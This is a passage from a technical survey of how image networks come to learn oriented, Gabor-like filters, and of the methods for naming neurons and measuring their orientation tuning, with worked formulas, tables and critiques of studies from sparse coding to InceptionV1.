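Some networks failed to learn oriented filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, note that two popular kinds tend to learn weights that span the entire input. These are autoencoders without any added penalty, which learn to reproduce their input, and restricted Boltzmann machines, which use a layer of on–off units to learn how probable each input is. Adding a sparsity penalty was a common remedy. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) stacked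 two restricted Boltzmann machines with this penalty and got edge detectors in the first layer.

*Modeling correlations in spontaneous activity of visual cortex*, by Wang, Jancke and Wiskott (2013), is a late example of this reasoning. They trained a deep Boltzmann machine, a relative of these networks, on 50,000 whitened patches of natural images. Its 900 first-layer units learned oriented, Gabor-like filters, and many second-layer units combined filters with similar angles or the same location. They concluded that the network was a meaningful model of basic receptive fields in early visual cortex. They used no sparsity penalty, but they started the first-layer units with biases of about −4, which gives each unit roughly a 2 per cent chance of being on. This may also have encouraged sparse activity.

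They also ran a test based on recordings from cats. Without visual input, the activity in a cat's visual cortex sometimes resembles its response to a grating at a particular angle. The network's spontaneous patterns also resembled its responses to gratings, reaching correlations of about 0.50, whereas random patterns seldom reached 0.2. According to Wang and colleagues, sparse deep belief nets have similar filters but match the cat recordings less well, although they left a quantitative comparison for later. If that is right, two models can have similar filters and still differ in how closely they resemble the cortex.

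### Localised filters under gradient descent

AlexNet was trained without a sparsity penalty or any requirement that its outputs be independent. It learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) asked whether gradient descent alone could produce localised filters. They used a small network in which every neuron has a weight for every pixel, so the design does not confine a filter to one region.

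The images were artificial. Each started as smooth Gaussian noise $z$ with the same statistics at every position. Each pixel was then transformed to $\psi(gz)/Z(g)$, where $\psi$ is a function that levels off at both ends, $g$ is the gain, and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. At low gain the images are nearly Gaussian and look blurry. At high gain most pixels lie close to one of two extremes, with sharp edges between light and dark regions. The network's task was to classify each image as coming from a class with fine blotches or one with coarse blotches.

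With 100 hidden neurons, the network classified more than 98 per cent of the images correctly. About half the neurons, those that detected the coarse class, had developed localised receptive fields, while the others had fine oscillating patterns that spread over the image. As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariances. It did the task almost as well, but none of its receptive fields were localised, so the localisation must come from higher-order statistics.

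To find out which ones, they simplified the problem to a single neuron with a fixed bias and a cubic polynomial activation function. Its weights then change according to one term that depends on covariances and another that depends on the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the four-pixel statistics that covariances don't predict. The cumulant is zero for Gaussian images. When they removed the cumulant term, the weights did not localise at any gain. When they kept it, the width of the receptive field closely followed that of the cumulant's main component.

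The order of learning fits this account. Early in training, networks trained on sharp-edged images had the same error as networks trained on Gaussian ones, and the errors diverged only when the receptive fields began to localise. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026), which uses a different model of data, also reports that networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones.

Lufkin and colleagues worked out how a localised field forms over time. They made three assumptions about the images: distant pixels are nearly independent, the statistics are the same at every position, and an image is as likely as its negative. Further assumptions simplify how the other pixels vary once one pixel is known. Early in training, the weights $w$ of a single rectified neuron then follow

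$$\frac{dw}{dt}\;\propto\;\varphi(a)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,\qquad a=\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w\cdot\Sigma_1 w}}$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the two classes. If pixels have a variance of 1, each entry of $a$ is the correlation between one pixel and the neuron's weighted sum, for images of the second class. The last term keeps the weights from growing without limit, so φ determines whether they localise.

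φ is a straight line for Gaussian pixels, but it curves upwards for pixels that are always 1 or −1, to about 1 per cent above the line at a correlation of 0.2 and 28 per cent above it at 0.8. Weights near the position that already correlates best with the neuron therefore receive disproportionately large updates, and a bump forms there. In 26 of 28 simulated runs with such pixels, the equation predicted the peak's position exactly.

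More generally, Lufkin and colleagues concluded that a receptive field becomes localised if the excess kurtosis of single pixels is sufficiently negative, and doesn't if it is sufficiently positive. Here gradient descent differs from ICA, which found localised filters in data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66. They haven't tested the condition on photographs. They also acknowledge that their model doesn't produce orientation selectivity. Principal components have the opposite limitation, since they are oriented but not localised.

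### Evidence from trained classifiers

Ricci and colleagues measured the excess kurtosis of the first-layer weighted sums in three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. The kurtosis was close to zero at the start, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters appeared during the rise and became sharper afterwards.

This makes it plausible that classifiers find their filters in roughly the way ICA does, but the rise in kurtosis could also be a result of the filters forming. Gabor filters give sparse outputs on photographs however they arise, so any process that turned random weights into Gabor filters would raise the kurtosis. Lufkin and colleagues gave a further reason for doubt when they proved that, for data from elliptical distributions, some of which are very heavy-tailed, a single neuron's weights settle into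 sinusoids even if the kurtosis of its output is infinite.

The two results are compatible, because whitened elliptical data look the same in every direction, so their high kurtosis doesn't favour any particular filter. With photographs, kurtosis does depend on the filter. When Ricci and colleagues compared Gabor filters with random filters on ImageNet patches, the average fourth power of the outputs seemed to be more than twice as large for the Gabor filters, although the estimate converged slowly.

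Ricci and colleagues analysed mathematically how much data it takes to find one non-Gaussian direction hidden in $d$-dimensional noise. FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of $d^4$ examples, and ordinary gradient descent about $d^3$. Gradient descent with a smoothed objective can succeed with $d^2$, but only if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data. For a grey patch of 12 by 12 pixels, $d^2$ is about 21,000 and $d^4$ about 430 million. On real ImageNet patches, FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction with only $2d^2$ patches. Ricci and colleagues attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of photographs, but the two more specific explanations they tested, third-order statistics and heavier tails, did not account for it. They call building a synthetic model of images that yields both localised and oriented filters an "intriguing challenge", so nobody had yet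 derived AlexNet's filters from a simple description of photographs.

### Filter covariances and gradients

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, start from the trained network instead of the statistics of its images. Write the filters of a layer as the rows of a matrix $W$. For the first layer, their proposal is that after training

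$$W^\top W\;\propto\;\sum \nabla f\,(\nabla f)^\top$$

where the sum runs over patches of the training images. The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how much the network's output would change if each pixel in the patch became slightly brighter. Roughly, the filters come to emphasise the pixel patterns that most affect the output. The two sides had correlations above 0.9 in most layers of AlexNet and other networks trained on ImageNet. The proof, however, covers only a single step of gradient descent from weights of zero.

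Some of the agreement is built in because the output depends on a patch only through the filters, which always makes the gradient a combination of those filters. But Beaglehole and colleagues found lower correlations before training, so this can't explain all of the agreement. They also tested a kernel machine, which has no filters and predicts an image's category by comparing its patches with those of training images. They trained it, computed the right-hand side of the formula, used the result to reweight the pixels, and repeated these steps. On photographs of house numbers, the main patterns that emerged looked like edge detectors and also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. On two other datasets, the patterns often resembled Gabor filters at various angles.

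Beaglehole and colleagues infer that edge detectors come from the nature of the task, not from the architecture. The kernel machine is good evidence that the architecture is not the source, but the claim about the task is harder to reconcile with sparse coding and ICA, which find edges without any task. The learned patterns raised accuracy from 81.38 to 85.02 per cent on house numbers, but only from 67.74 to 67.97 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

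The formula also does not determine each neuron's filter, because many different sets of filters have the same $W^\top W$. A layer of plaid filters, like the four in the vision transformer example, can have the same $W^\top W$ as a layer of plain vertical and horizontal gratings. Explaining orientation-selective neurons therefore requires another factor that distinguishes the two layers. Rectification is a natural candidate because it acts on each neuron separately.

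### Sufficient causes and actual causes

All these models show that the statistics of photographs, together with some learning rule, are enough to produce edge-like filters, but not that a given classifier learned its filters for the same reason. Sparse coding, ICA, Boltzmann machines and kernel machines all optimise different things, so the more of these models succeed, the less we can infer about the cause from any one success. AlexNet might have oriented filters because they help to separate its categories, because gradient descent tends towards strongly non-Gaussian directions whatever the categories are, or for both reasons. The Gaussian control of Ingrosso and Goldt is more informative than another reproduction because it removes the supposed cause and the effect disappears, but they used a small network and artificial images. Running the same test on a full-sized classifier would require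 retraining it on altered photographs.

Training on natural photographs does not always produce oriented filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 with four learning rules, including backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients. None learned clearly oriented first-layer filters. The filters were patches of opposing colours. Their average score for resembling Gabor filters was 1.99 with backpropagation, compared with 1.73 for random, untrained filters, with standard deviations of about 0.5. Yet Bertoni and colleagues got oriented filters from a greyscale version of the same dataset. The two experiments differed in their networks as well as in their use of colour, so it is unclear which mattered.

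### The fit to cortical cells

Sparse coding and ICA are appealing largely because their filters resemble simple cells. Wu and colleagues tested how far this resemblance goes, using recordings from the primary visual cortex of two awake macaques. The monkeys had viewed up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns, including 1,600 bars and gratings; the rest were curves, corners, crosses and combinations. For each cell, Wu and colleagues built small convolutional networks to predict its responses. Some had fixed Gabor filters in the first layer, and others had the more varied filters that sparse coding learns when it has many patterns to work with.

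The varied filters gave significantly better predictions for cells that earlier work had found to be selective for complex patterns. A model that reproduces only Gabor filters therefore leaves out part of what these cells do, even though Gabor filters first made sparse coding look like a theory of the cortex. The size of the advantage depends on the stimuli, more than four-fifths of which were complex patterns. Wu and colleagues also excluded about a third of the 2,121 recorded cells, mostly because those cells responded weakly to all the stimuli.

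*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* also compares which images produce similar activity in each network with which images produce similar activity in the human primary visual cortex, as measured by brain scans. Even less intuitively, the untrained network matched the brain better than the one trained with backpropagation, by 0.034 on the similarity score. Each scan measurement pools the activity of many cells, so a network can do well on this comparison without any neuron that resembles a simple cell.

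## Naming neurons by the images that excite them

Beyond the first layer, a neuron's weights no longer form a picture, so researchers look at the images that make the neuron active. Most of the names that people have given to neurons come from an informal procedure:

1. Run a collection of images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Sort the image patches by activation, dropping patches that overlap, so that one photograph can't fill the top of the list.
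3. Display the top few patches, each cropped to the neuron's receptive field.
4. Look for something they have in common and choose a word for it.
5. Check the word against another view of the neuron, such as a synthesised image or its strongest connections.

The few patches that excite a neuron most are a tiny fraction of all the patches it processes. A first-layer neuron in AlexNet has 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions per image, so it processes about 151 million patches across the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. A display of the top nine shows roughly one patch in 17 million.

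For the fourth step, nobody knows how many images to keep or how to combine them, as Erhan, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Often only part of a patch produces the activation, and it is hard to tell by eye which part.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan and his co-authors saw no need to restrict the search to existing images. Their alternative, activation maximisation, synthesises an image by solving

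$$x^*=\underset{\|x\|=\rho}{\arg\max}\;h(x)$$

where $h$ is the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, before any rectification. The search starts from random pixels. It computes the gradient of $h$ with respect to the pixels and changes them a little in that direction. Then it rescales the image to the norm ρ, the average norm of the images in the dataset, and repeats the process until $h$ hardly increases.

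Without the fixed norm, the search could keep raising $h$ just by increasing the contrast. Tsai and Cox (2015) impose the same constraint for this reason in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, and add that a neuron's sensitivity to contrast is less interesting when the question is which pattern it prefers.

In the first layer $h(x)=w\cdot x+b$, and its gradient is the filter $w$ itself, whatever the image. A step of size η therefore gives

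$$x_{\text{new}}=\rho\,\frac{x+\eta w}{\|x+\eta w\|}$$

Adding some of the filter turns the image towards it, and rescaling doesn't undo the turn. Unless the search happens to start at the exact negative of the filter, it ends at

$$x^*=\rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

This is a rescaled copy of the filter, as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also implies. The method is useful in deeper layers, where the gradient changes with the image.

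Erhan and colleagues tried it on a three-layer deep belief net and a three-layer stack of autoencoders that learn to restore corrupted images, both trained without category labels. On 12×12 patches of photographs, second-layer neurons in the deep belief net yielded gratings and Gabor-like patterns, while deeper neurons in the autoencoders yielded more complicated patterns, including corners. The first-layer filters of the deep belief net did not look like Gabor filters, and Erhan and colleagues remark that they might have dismissed it as a bad model of photographs if they had looked only at that layer. This is evidence against judging unsupervised networks by their first layer, which was common at the time.

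They ran the search from nine random starting images for each neuron. For third-layer neurons, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a third-layer activation is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks. They also tested each synthesised image on the other neurons, and it mostly excited the neuron they had made it for. But with patches of 20×20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single image.

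Larger networks made the problem harder. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) notes that earlier synthesised images were less recognisable, and adds several forms of regularisation, meaning extra terms or steps that steer the search towards more natural-looking pictures. Feucht and Bau single out a 2017 method that combines many such improvements. The website OpenAI Microscope used this method to show every unit of several networks. A regularised image is clearer, but it depends on both the neuron and somebody's idea of what an image should look like, and a viewer can't easily tell which of the two a given detail comes from.

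### Projecting activations back to pixels

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) traces activation maximisation from deep belief nets to a large autoencoder, and describes a different approach for convolutional networks, which came from Zeiler and Fergus. They objected that activation maximisation needs a careful choice of starting image and doesn't reveal which changes to an image the neuron tolerates. Their method, the deconvolutional projection, starts from a photograph that excites the neuron. It keeps one activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and works back to the pixels, repeating three operations at each layer:

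- Unpooling reverses max-pooling. On the way up, the network records where the largest activation in each neighbourhood was, and on the way down the projection puts the value back there.
- Rectification replaces negative values with zero.
- Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the patch it came from.

For a first-layer neuron, this produces the filter multiplied by the activation, so the picture is the same for every photograph. In deeper layers, the photograph affects the shape of the projection only through the recorded pooling positions. For example, the second-layer neuron described earlier responds to an edge whichever side is light. The projection sends equal values back through its two opposite filters, so without pooling they would cancel out and leave nothing visible. Zeiler and Fergus's network pools after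 the first layer, so the two filters would usually land in different places and leave something visible.

Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest activations for each of a random selection of neurons, with the projections beside the image patches that produced them. Layer 2 responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards, and dogs in varied poses.

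The patches alone can mislead. For one layer-5 neuron, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all highlighted the grass in the background. To check that projections show the right region, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over three test photographs and recorded the neuron's total activation at each position. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the region in the projection. The same test showed that the most active neuron need not be the one that matters most for the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 neuron responded to text on the car, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel.

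They also followed each neuron's strongest activation through training. Some of the pictures changed abruptly because a different photograph had begun to produce the strongest activation. A name based on one image could therefore change after a small change in the weights.

### Ranked image regions

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) used the photographs without any projection. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, they treated single neurons of a network much like AlexNet as object detectors. They computed a neuron's activation on about 10 million image regions that the network had not trained on, sorted the regions by activation, removed overlapping ones and displayed the top 16. They did not average the regions, because an average would blur together any distinct kinds of image that excite the same neuron.

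They showed six of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, chosen as a representative sample. One responded to people, one to text and one to red blobs. Another responded to dog faces and arrays of dots. The main text mentions both, but the figure caption calls it a dot-array neuron and groups it with those that capture texture and material. A dog's eyes and nose are dark dots on a lighter background, so perhaps the neuron responds to a single property that English has no word for. It may instead respond to unrelated properties, as polysemantic neurons do, and sixteen pictures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

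### The face and cat neurons

The best-known named neurons of this period come from Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder with a billion connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without category labels, using 1,000 machines for three days. Then they tested whether any single neuron could distinguish faces from other images. (The network doesn't share weights between positions, so each of its neurons looks at only one place.)

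The test set had 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. Each neuron's score was its best accuracy across 20 thresholds, with an image counted as a face if the neuron's activation exceeded the threshold. The tests for human bodies and cat faces used the same method and the same proportion of positive images. The linear filters in the table are 100,000 random patches from the training set, each used as a template.

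| Concept | Always answering "no" | Best neuron, untrained network | Best first-layer neuron | Best linear filter | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 74.6% |

The cat neuron is less impressive than its fame suggests, since always answering "no" is right nearly two-thirds of the time. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 74.8 per cent for cats and 76.7 for bodies.)

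Le and colleagues chose each neuron and threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, which inflates the scores, but probably not by much. With 37,000 images, chance moves an accuracy of about 80 per cent by about 0.2 percentage points, so it would add only about one point to the best score among a million equally good neurons. A more serious problem is that the faces came from one collection and the other images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections, such as framing, would help a neuron tell them apart. A control experiment partly addresses this. When the team removed every training frame in which a face detector found a face and retrained the network, the best neuron scored only 72.5 per cent. The framing of the test images had not changed, so the original network must have learned something from the faces.

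To verify the label, Le and colleagues also displayed the 48 test images that excited the face neuron most, along with a synthesised image. They took both as confirmation that the neuron had learned the concept of faces. But at the best of the 20 thresholds, the neuron misclassified 18.3 per cent of the test set, or about 6,800 images. The 48 images don't show these errors because they are only the top 0.13 per cent of the ranking.

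### Naming neurons in a scene network

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) paid online workers to name neurons. Until then, researchers had mostly named neurons themselves, and they usually knew what they hoped to find. Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

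They first worked out which part of each image excited the neuron. For every image, they made about 5,000 copies, each with a random 11×11 patch covering a different spot, and mapped how much the neuron's activation changed. They then averaged these maps over the neuron's top images to get its actual receptive field, rather than the region that could affect it in principle. The table gives the side length of each region in pixels for the scene network.

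| Layer | Theoretical size | Measured size (average) |
|---|---|---|
| First, after pooling | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth | 131 | 60.0 |
| Fifth, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 |

In the fifth layer, the measured region covers only about 14 per cent of the theoretical area. Someone who views patches cropped to the theoretical size sees mostly pixels that hardly affect the neuron, and may well name the neuron after what those pixels show. In the first layer, the two regions are nearly the same size.

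The workers saw the 60 images that most excited a neuron, cut down to the regions that mattered. They wrote a name, such as "vertical lines", marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the name to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues defined a neuron's precision as the percentage of images that fitted the name.

About 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent. Among these, early-layer neurons tended to be named for simple elements and colours, and later-layer neurons for objects and scenes. The other 40 per cent or so include first-layer neurons, which is surprising because the first layer is supposed to be easy to name. Workers looking at tiny crops of photographs may not have thought of a word like "lines", or those neurons' top images may have been mixed.

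Precision is also an easy test to pass, because the same person names the neuron and decides which images fit the name. A vaguer name fits more images, so "edges" will nearly always score at least as high as "vertical edges", although it predicts less. Precision also doesn't measure how many other vertical edges in the collection leave the neuron inactive.

In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 neurons were named for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. Each lamp neuron responded to a particular type of lamp. The network had never received labels for these objects. The number of neurons for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for distinguishing scenes (0.84) than with how often it occurred (0.54). But 115 of the 256 neurons did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that these represented textures or parts.

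They also compared some of the object neurons with images in which people had outlined every object, and many of the neurons located their objects well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reached a similar result on a larger scale, without asking workers for names. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours.

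### Sorting InceptionV1's early neurons

None of these studies paid much attention to orientation after the first layer. Researchers did so in 2020, when they sorted the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers by hand, 1,056 in all, including the Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors of the first layer. They looked at synthesised images, at images that excited each neuron, and at the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. The weights are a stronger check than a second set of pictures, since they determine how a neuron computes its activation.

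In the second layer, they found "complex Gabor" neurons, which resemble complex cells. Each second-layer filter covers a single position, so it has just one weight for each first-layer neuron. A complex Gabor neuron has positive weights for several Gabor filters at similar angles, including pairs with opposite signs. A little arithmetic shows why this produces tolerance of position. Suppose a grating at the preferred angle has phase ψ, and a Gabor filter's weighted sum is $\cos\psi$. After rectification, the filter and its negative together contribute $|\cos\psi|$, which still drops to zero at ψ = 90°. A second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, contributes $|\sin\psi|$, and

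$$1\;\le\;|\cos\psi|+|\sin\psi|\;\le\;\sqrt2$$

The total never falls below 71 per cent of its maximum, wherever the stripes are. The angle of the stripes still matters, because all four filters respond only to stripes at roughly the same angle.

About a quarter of the third-layer neurons prefer a single long line to a Gabor pattern. The layer also has detectors for tiny curves and corners, built from edges at neighbouring positions and different angles. These detectors all respond moderately to incomplete versions of their preferred pattern. In the fourth layer, the team found clearer curves, small circles and triangles, and neurons for black-and-white images. Nearly all the large weights of the black-and-white neuron they examined are negative and come from colour detectors, so it is active when colour is absent. Someone naming this neuron from the images that excite it could easily name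 something present in them instead.

From the weights, the team found that some neurons in the fifth layer combine several cues for the boundary between two objects, such as a change in colour or in the fineness of a texture, largely regardless of the direction of the change. These neurons look like edge or curve detectors in both synthesised and exciting images, so a viewer with only the pictures would have misidentified them.

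The team suspected that some families of neurons were real, but called many of them categories of convenience or said they had low confidence in them. They devoted whole articles to some neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others. Many fifth-layer neurons were hard to describe simply because they seemed to be developing towards some animal part but also responded to much else. The team compared a synthesised image to a variable name in a program, which is easier to remember than a number but doesn't describe everything the variable does. They even left open whether curve detectors really detect curves, which would take controlled experiments to answer.

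### Invariance that a single image hides

If a neuron tolerates changes in position, a single best image can't show that tolerance. Researchers noticed this early. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a web page, shows a typical unit's best image beside the changes that barely reduce its response, and argues that showing these changes adds information. Some of this early work estimated the tolerated changes from the curvature of the response around its peak. Zeiler and Fergus doubted that this would work in higher layers, where the tolerated changes are too complicated for such a simple approximation.

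Tsai and Cox studied how a neuron responds to images further from the one that excites it most. They treated images as lists of numbers and measured the angle δ between each image and the neuron's best one. At each of five values of δ, their method finds the images with the highest and lowest responses. These responses are equal for a linear neuron without a bias, because its response to any image with the same norm as the best one is cos δ times the maximum. If a neuron's response depends on the orientation of stripes but not their phase, the highest response stays near the maximum as the stripes shift, and the lowest falls quickly as they rotate. The method needs no gradients, so in principle researchers could also use it on biological cells.

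*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) explains why activation maximisation misses tolerance to phase. The standard model of a complex cell adds the squares of two Gabor outputs a quarter of a cycle apart, so its response is the same at every phase, because $\cos^2\psi+\sin^2\psi=1$. Repeated searches on such a cell could end at different phases and so reveal the tolerance. But a cell that pools several slightly irregular simple cells, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed, responds slightly more to one phase than to the others. Even if its response stays above 80 per cent of the maximum at every phase, repeated searches will tend to find the same Gabor pattern, as they would for a simple cell.

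Erhan and colleagues searched from nine starting points for the image that most excites a neuron. When such searches converge on one image, they show that this image is easy to find, but the neuron may respond to other images too. Cadena and colleagues simulated a complex cell, which responds to a pattern at several positions, and found that four of six ordinary searches still ended at the single best image.

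Their remedy is to synthesise a batch of images together, maximising

$$L=\sum_i h(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i\log P(x_i)+\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's activation, $P$ is the probability of an image under a model of natural images, and $d$ is the distance between the activations that two images produce in the preceding layer. The last term increases with the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Using the average distance instead would be worse, because half the images could end up at one phase and half at the opposite one, leaving the phases in between unexplored. For each neuron, λ was the largest value that kept the average activation above 90 per cent of the maximum.

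They applied this to VGG-19, an image classifier. For the 256 neurons in one of its middle layers, the smallest distance within a batch grew between twofold and a hundredfold, while activation fell by no more than 10 per cent. Neurons with random weights tolerated much less variation, so most of the tolerance comes from training. One neuron responded to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour, at any phase and angle. Its single best image would show the grid at one angle, so a viewer might reasonably have called the neuron orientation-selective.

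The opposite mistake can happen with methods that maximise a neuron's activation at all positions together instead of at one. For a VGG-19 neuron that activated only when a circular pattern appeared in one corner of its receptive field, such a method produced an image that looked like a field of oriented edges. ResNet-50, a classifier with similar accuracy, had far fewer phase-invariant neurons in its early layers than VGG-19, so networks trained on the same images can differ in how many they have.

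Cadena and colleagues chose the 90 per cent threshold and the strength of the natural-image term by looking at the results, so their method still depends to some extent on visual judgement. It also covers only the top tenth of the neuron's range.

### Lower activations and missing images

The patches that excite a neuron most may account for little of its total activation. Suppose we apply the 3×3 edge filter, with no bias, to a collection containing 100 full-contrast vertical edges with the light on the right and 20,000 diagonal ones. The vertical edges give 3 each and the diagonal edges 2, so the vertical edges fill any display of the top nine, 16 or 60 patches. But they contribute only 300 to the neuron's total activation, while the diagonal edges contribute 40,000. The name "vertical edge" fits the neuron's strongest responses, which are less than 1 per cent of what it passes on to the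 next layer. A display of the top patches would need more than 100 of them to include a diagonal edge, but a random sample from each part of the activation range would reveal the diagonals.

The ranking also depends on which images the collection contains. The top images for Le and colleagues' human-body neuron were all black and white because the test set had no colour images of bodies, so they don't show whether colour affects the neuron's response. Synthesising an image avoids this limitation, but the result may be a pattern that never occurs in a photograph.

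Orientation is also hard to isolate because it occurs together with other properties in photographs. If a neuron's top patches all show a horizon, they share a horizontal edge, but probably also a lighter upper half, a change from blue to green and a finer texture below the line. The neuron may respond to any or several of these, and more photographs of horizons won't show which, because they have the same combination of properties.

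## Orientation tuning measured with controlled stimuli

With drawings, an experimenter can separately vary properties that occur together in photographs. Physiologists usually measure orientation selectivity by moving a bar or a grating across a cell's receptive field in different directions, as Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) explain in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*. Neural network researchers have adopted this method, mostly with still gratings.

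### From gratings to a tuning curve

The brightness of a grating at position $(x,y)$ is

$$I(x,y)=b+a\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\,(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)+\psi\right)$$

where $b$ is the mean brightness, $a$ sets the contrast, and θ, λ and ψ are the angle, spacing and phase, as in the Gabor formula. The experiment has five steps:

1. Draw a grating for every combination of a set of angles, spacings and phases, keeping $a$ and $b$ fixed.
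2. Run each grating through the network and record the neuron's activation.
3. Combine the activations for the different phases, for example by averaging them or taking the largest.
4. Pick the spacing that suits the neuron best, or average over the spacings too.
5. Plot the result against the angle.

Measuring orientation tuning requires testing each orientation at more than one phase. The 3×3 edge filter outputs 0 for a vertical grating whose light stripe falls on the left, so someone who tried only that phase would wrongly conclude that the neuron ignores vertical stripes.

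Contrast affects a neuron's measured tuning width when the neuron has a bias. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is $s\cos\varphi$ for stripes tilted by φ, where $s$ is proportional to the contrast. Without a bias, its activation falls to half its peak at 60°, whatever the contrast. With a bias of −2, it falls to half its peak at 34° when $s=3$ and at 24° when $s=2.4$, so lowering the contrast by a fifth makes the same neuron look more selective. A tuning width therefore means little unless the researchers also report the contrast.

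Networks are easier to test than brains in one respect, because a trained network normally gives the same activation every time it is shown the same stimulus. A cell's response varies from trial to trial, and Mazurek and colleagues estimate that a good assessment of direction selectivity takes at least eight trials at 45° steps, or four at 22.5° steps.

### Two selectivity indices

To compare thousands of neurons, researchers reduce each tuning curve to a number. The preferred-minus-orthogonal index compares the response $R$ at the best angle with the response at right angles to it:

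$$\frac{R_{\text{pref}}-R_{\text{orth}}}{R_{\text{pref}}+R_{\text{orth}}}$$

The vector index uses the whole curve:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k R(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k R(\theta_k)}$$

Each response is represented by an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is twice the stripe angle. The sum of the arrows is divided by their total length. Doubling the angles gives stripes at 0° and 180°, which look the same, arrows in the same direction. Arrows for perpendicular stripes point in opposite directions, so equal responses to them cancel.

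Suppose a neuron's responses are 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The preferred-minus-orthogonal index is (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.82. The vector index doubles each angle, so the arrows point to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The two arrows of length 0.4 cancel, which leaves 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The total length is 1.9, so the index is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47.

Both calculations have a numerator of 0.9, but the vector index also includes the responses at 45° and 135° in its denominator, so it falls as the tuning curve gets wider. The preferred-minus-orthogonal index ignores those angles. The table shows both indices when only the responses at those angles change, and adds a neuron with two preferred angles.

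| Responses at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | Preferred minus orthogonal | Vector index |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 1, 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

If "selective" means an index above 0.5, three of these four neurons are selective by one index, but only one neuron is selective by the other. The two indices differ even more for the 3×3 edge filter. Without a bias, and tested with coarse gratings at closely spaced angles, the filter has the maximum preferred-minus-orthogonal index of 1 but a vector index of only 0.33.

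The cutoff is also a convention. *Preference for concentric orientations in the mouse superior colliculus*, for example, uses 0.5 to decide which cells are selective for direction of motion. A claim that 60 per cent of a layer's neurons are orientation-selective is therefore hard to interpret without both the index and the cutoff, and even the name of the index may not specify the formula. Mazurek and colleagues use a version of the preferred-minus-orthogonal index that divides by the preferred response alone, which gives 0.9 for the worked example.

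They recommend the vector index because it copes better with noise. In one of their simulations, a cell with no selectivity got a preferred-minus-orthogonal score of 0.58 because the angle that happened to get the largest response counted as "preferred". Across many simulated cells with no selectivity, the vector index stayed close to zero. This argument is weaker for a network, whose activations don't vary between trials, but the vector index still has the advantage of using every angle.

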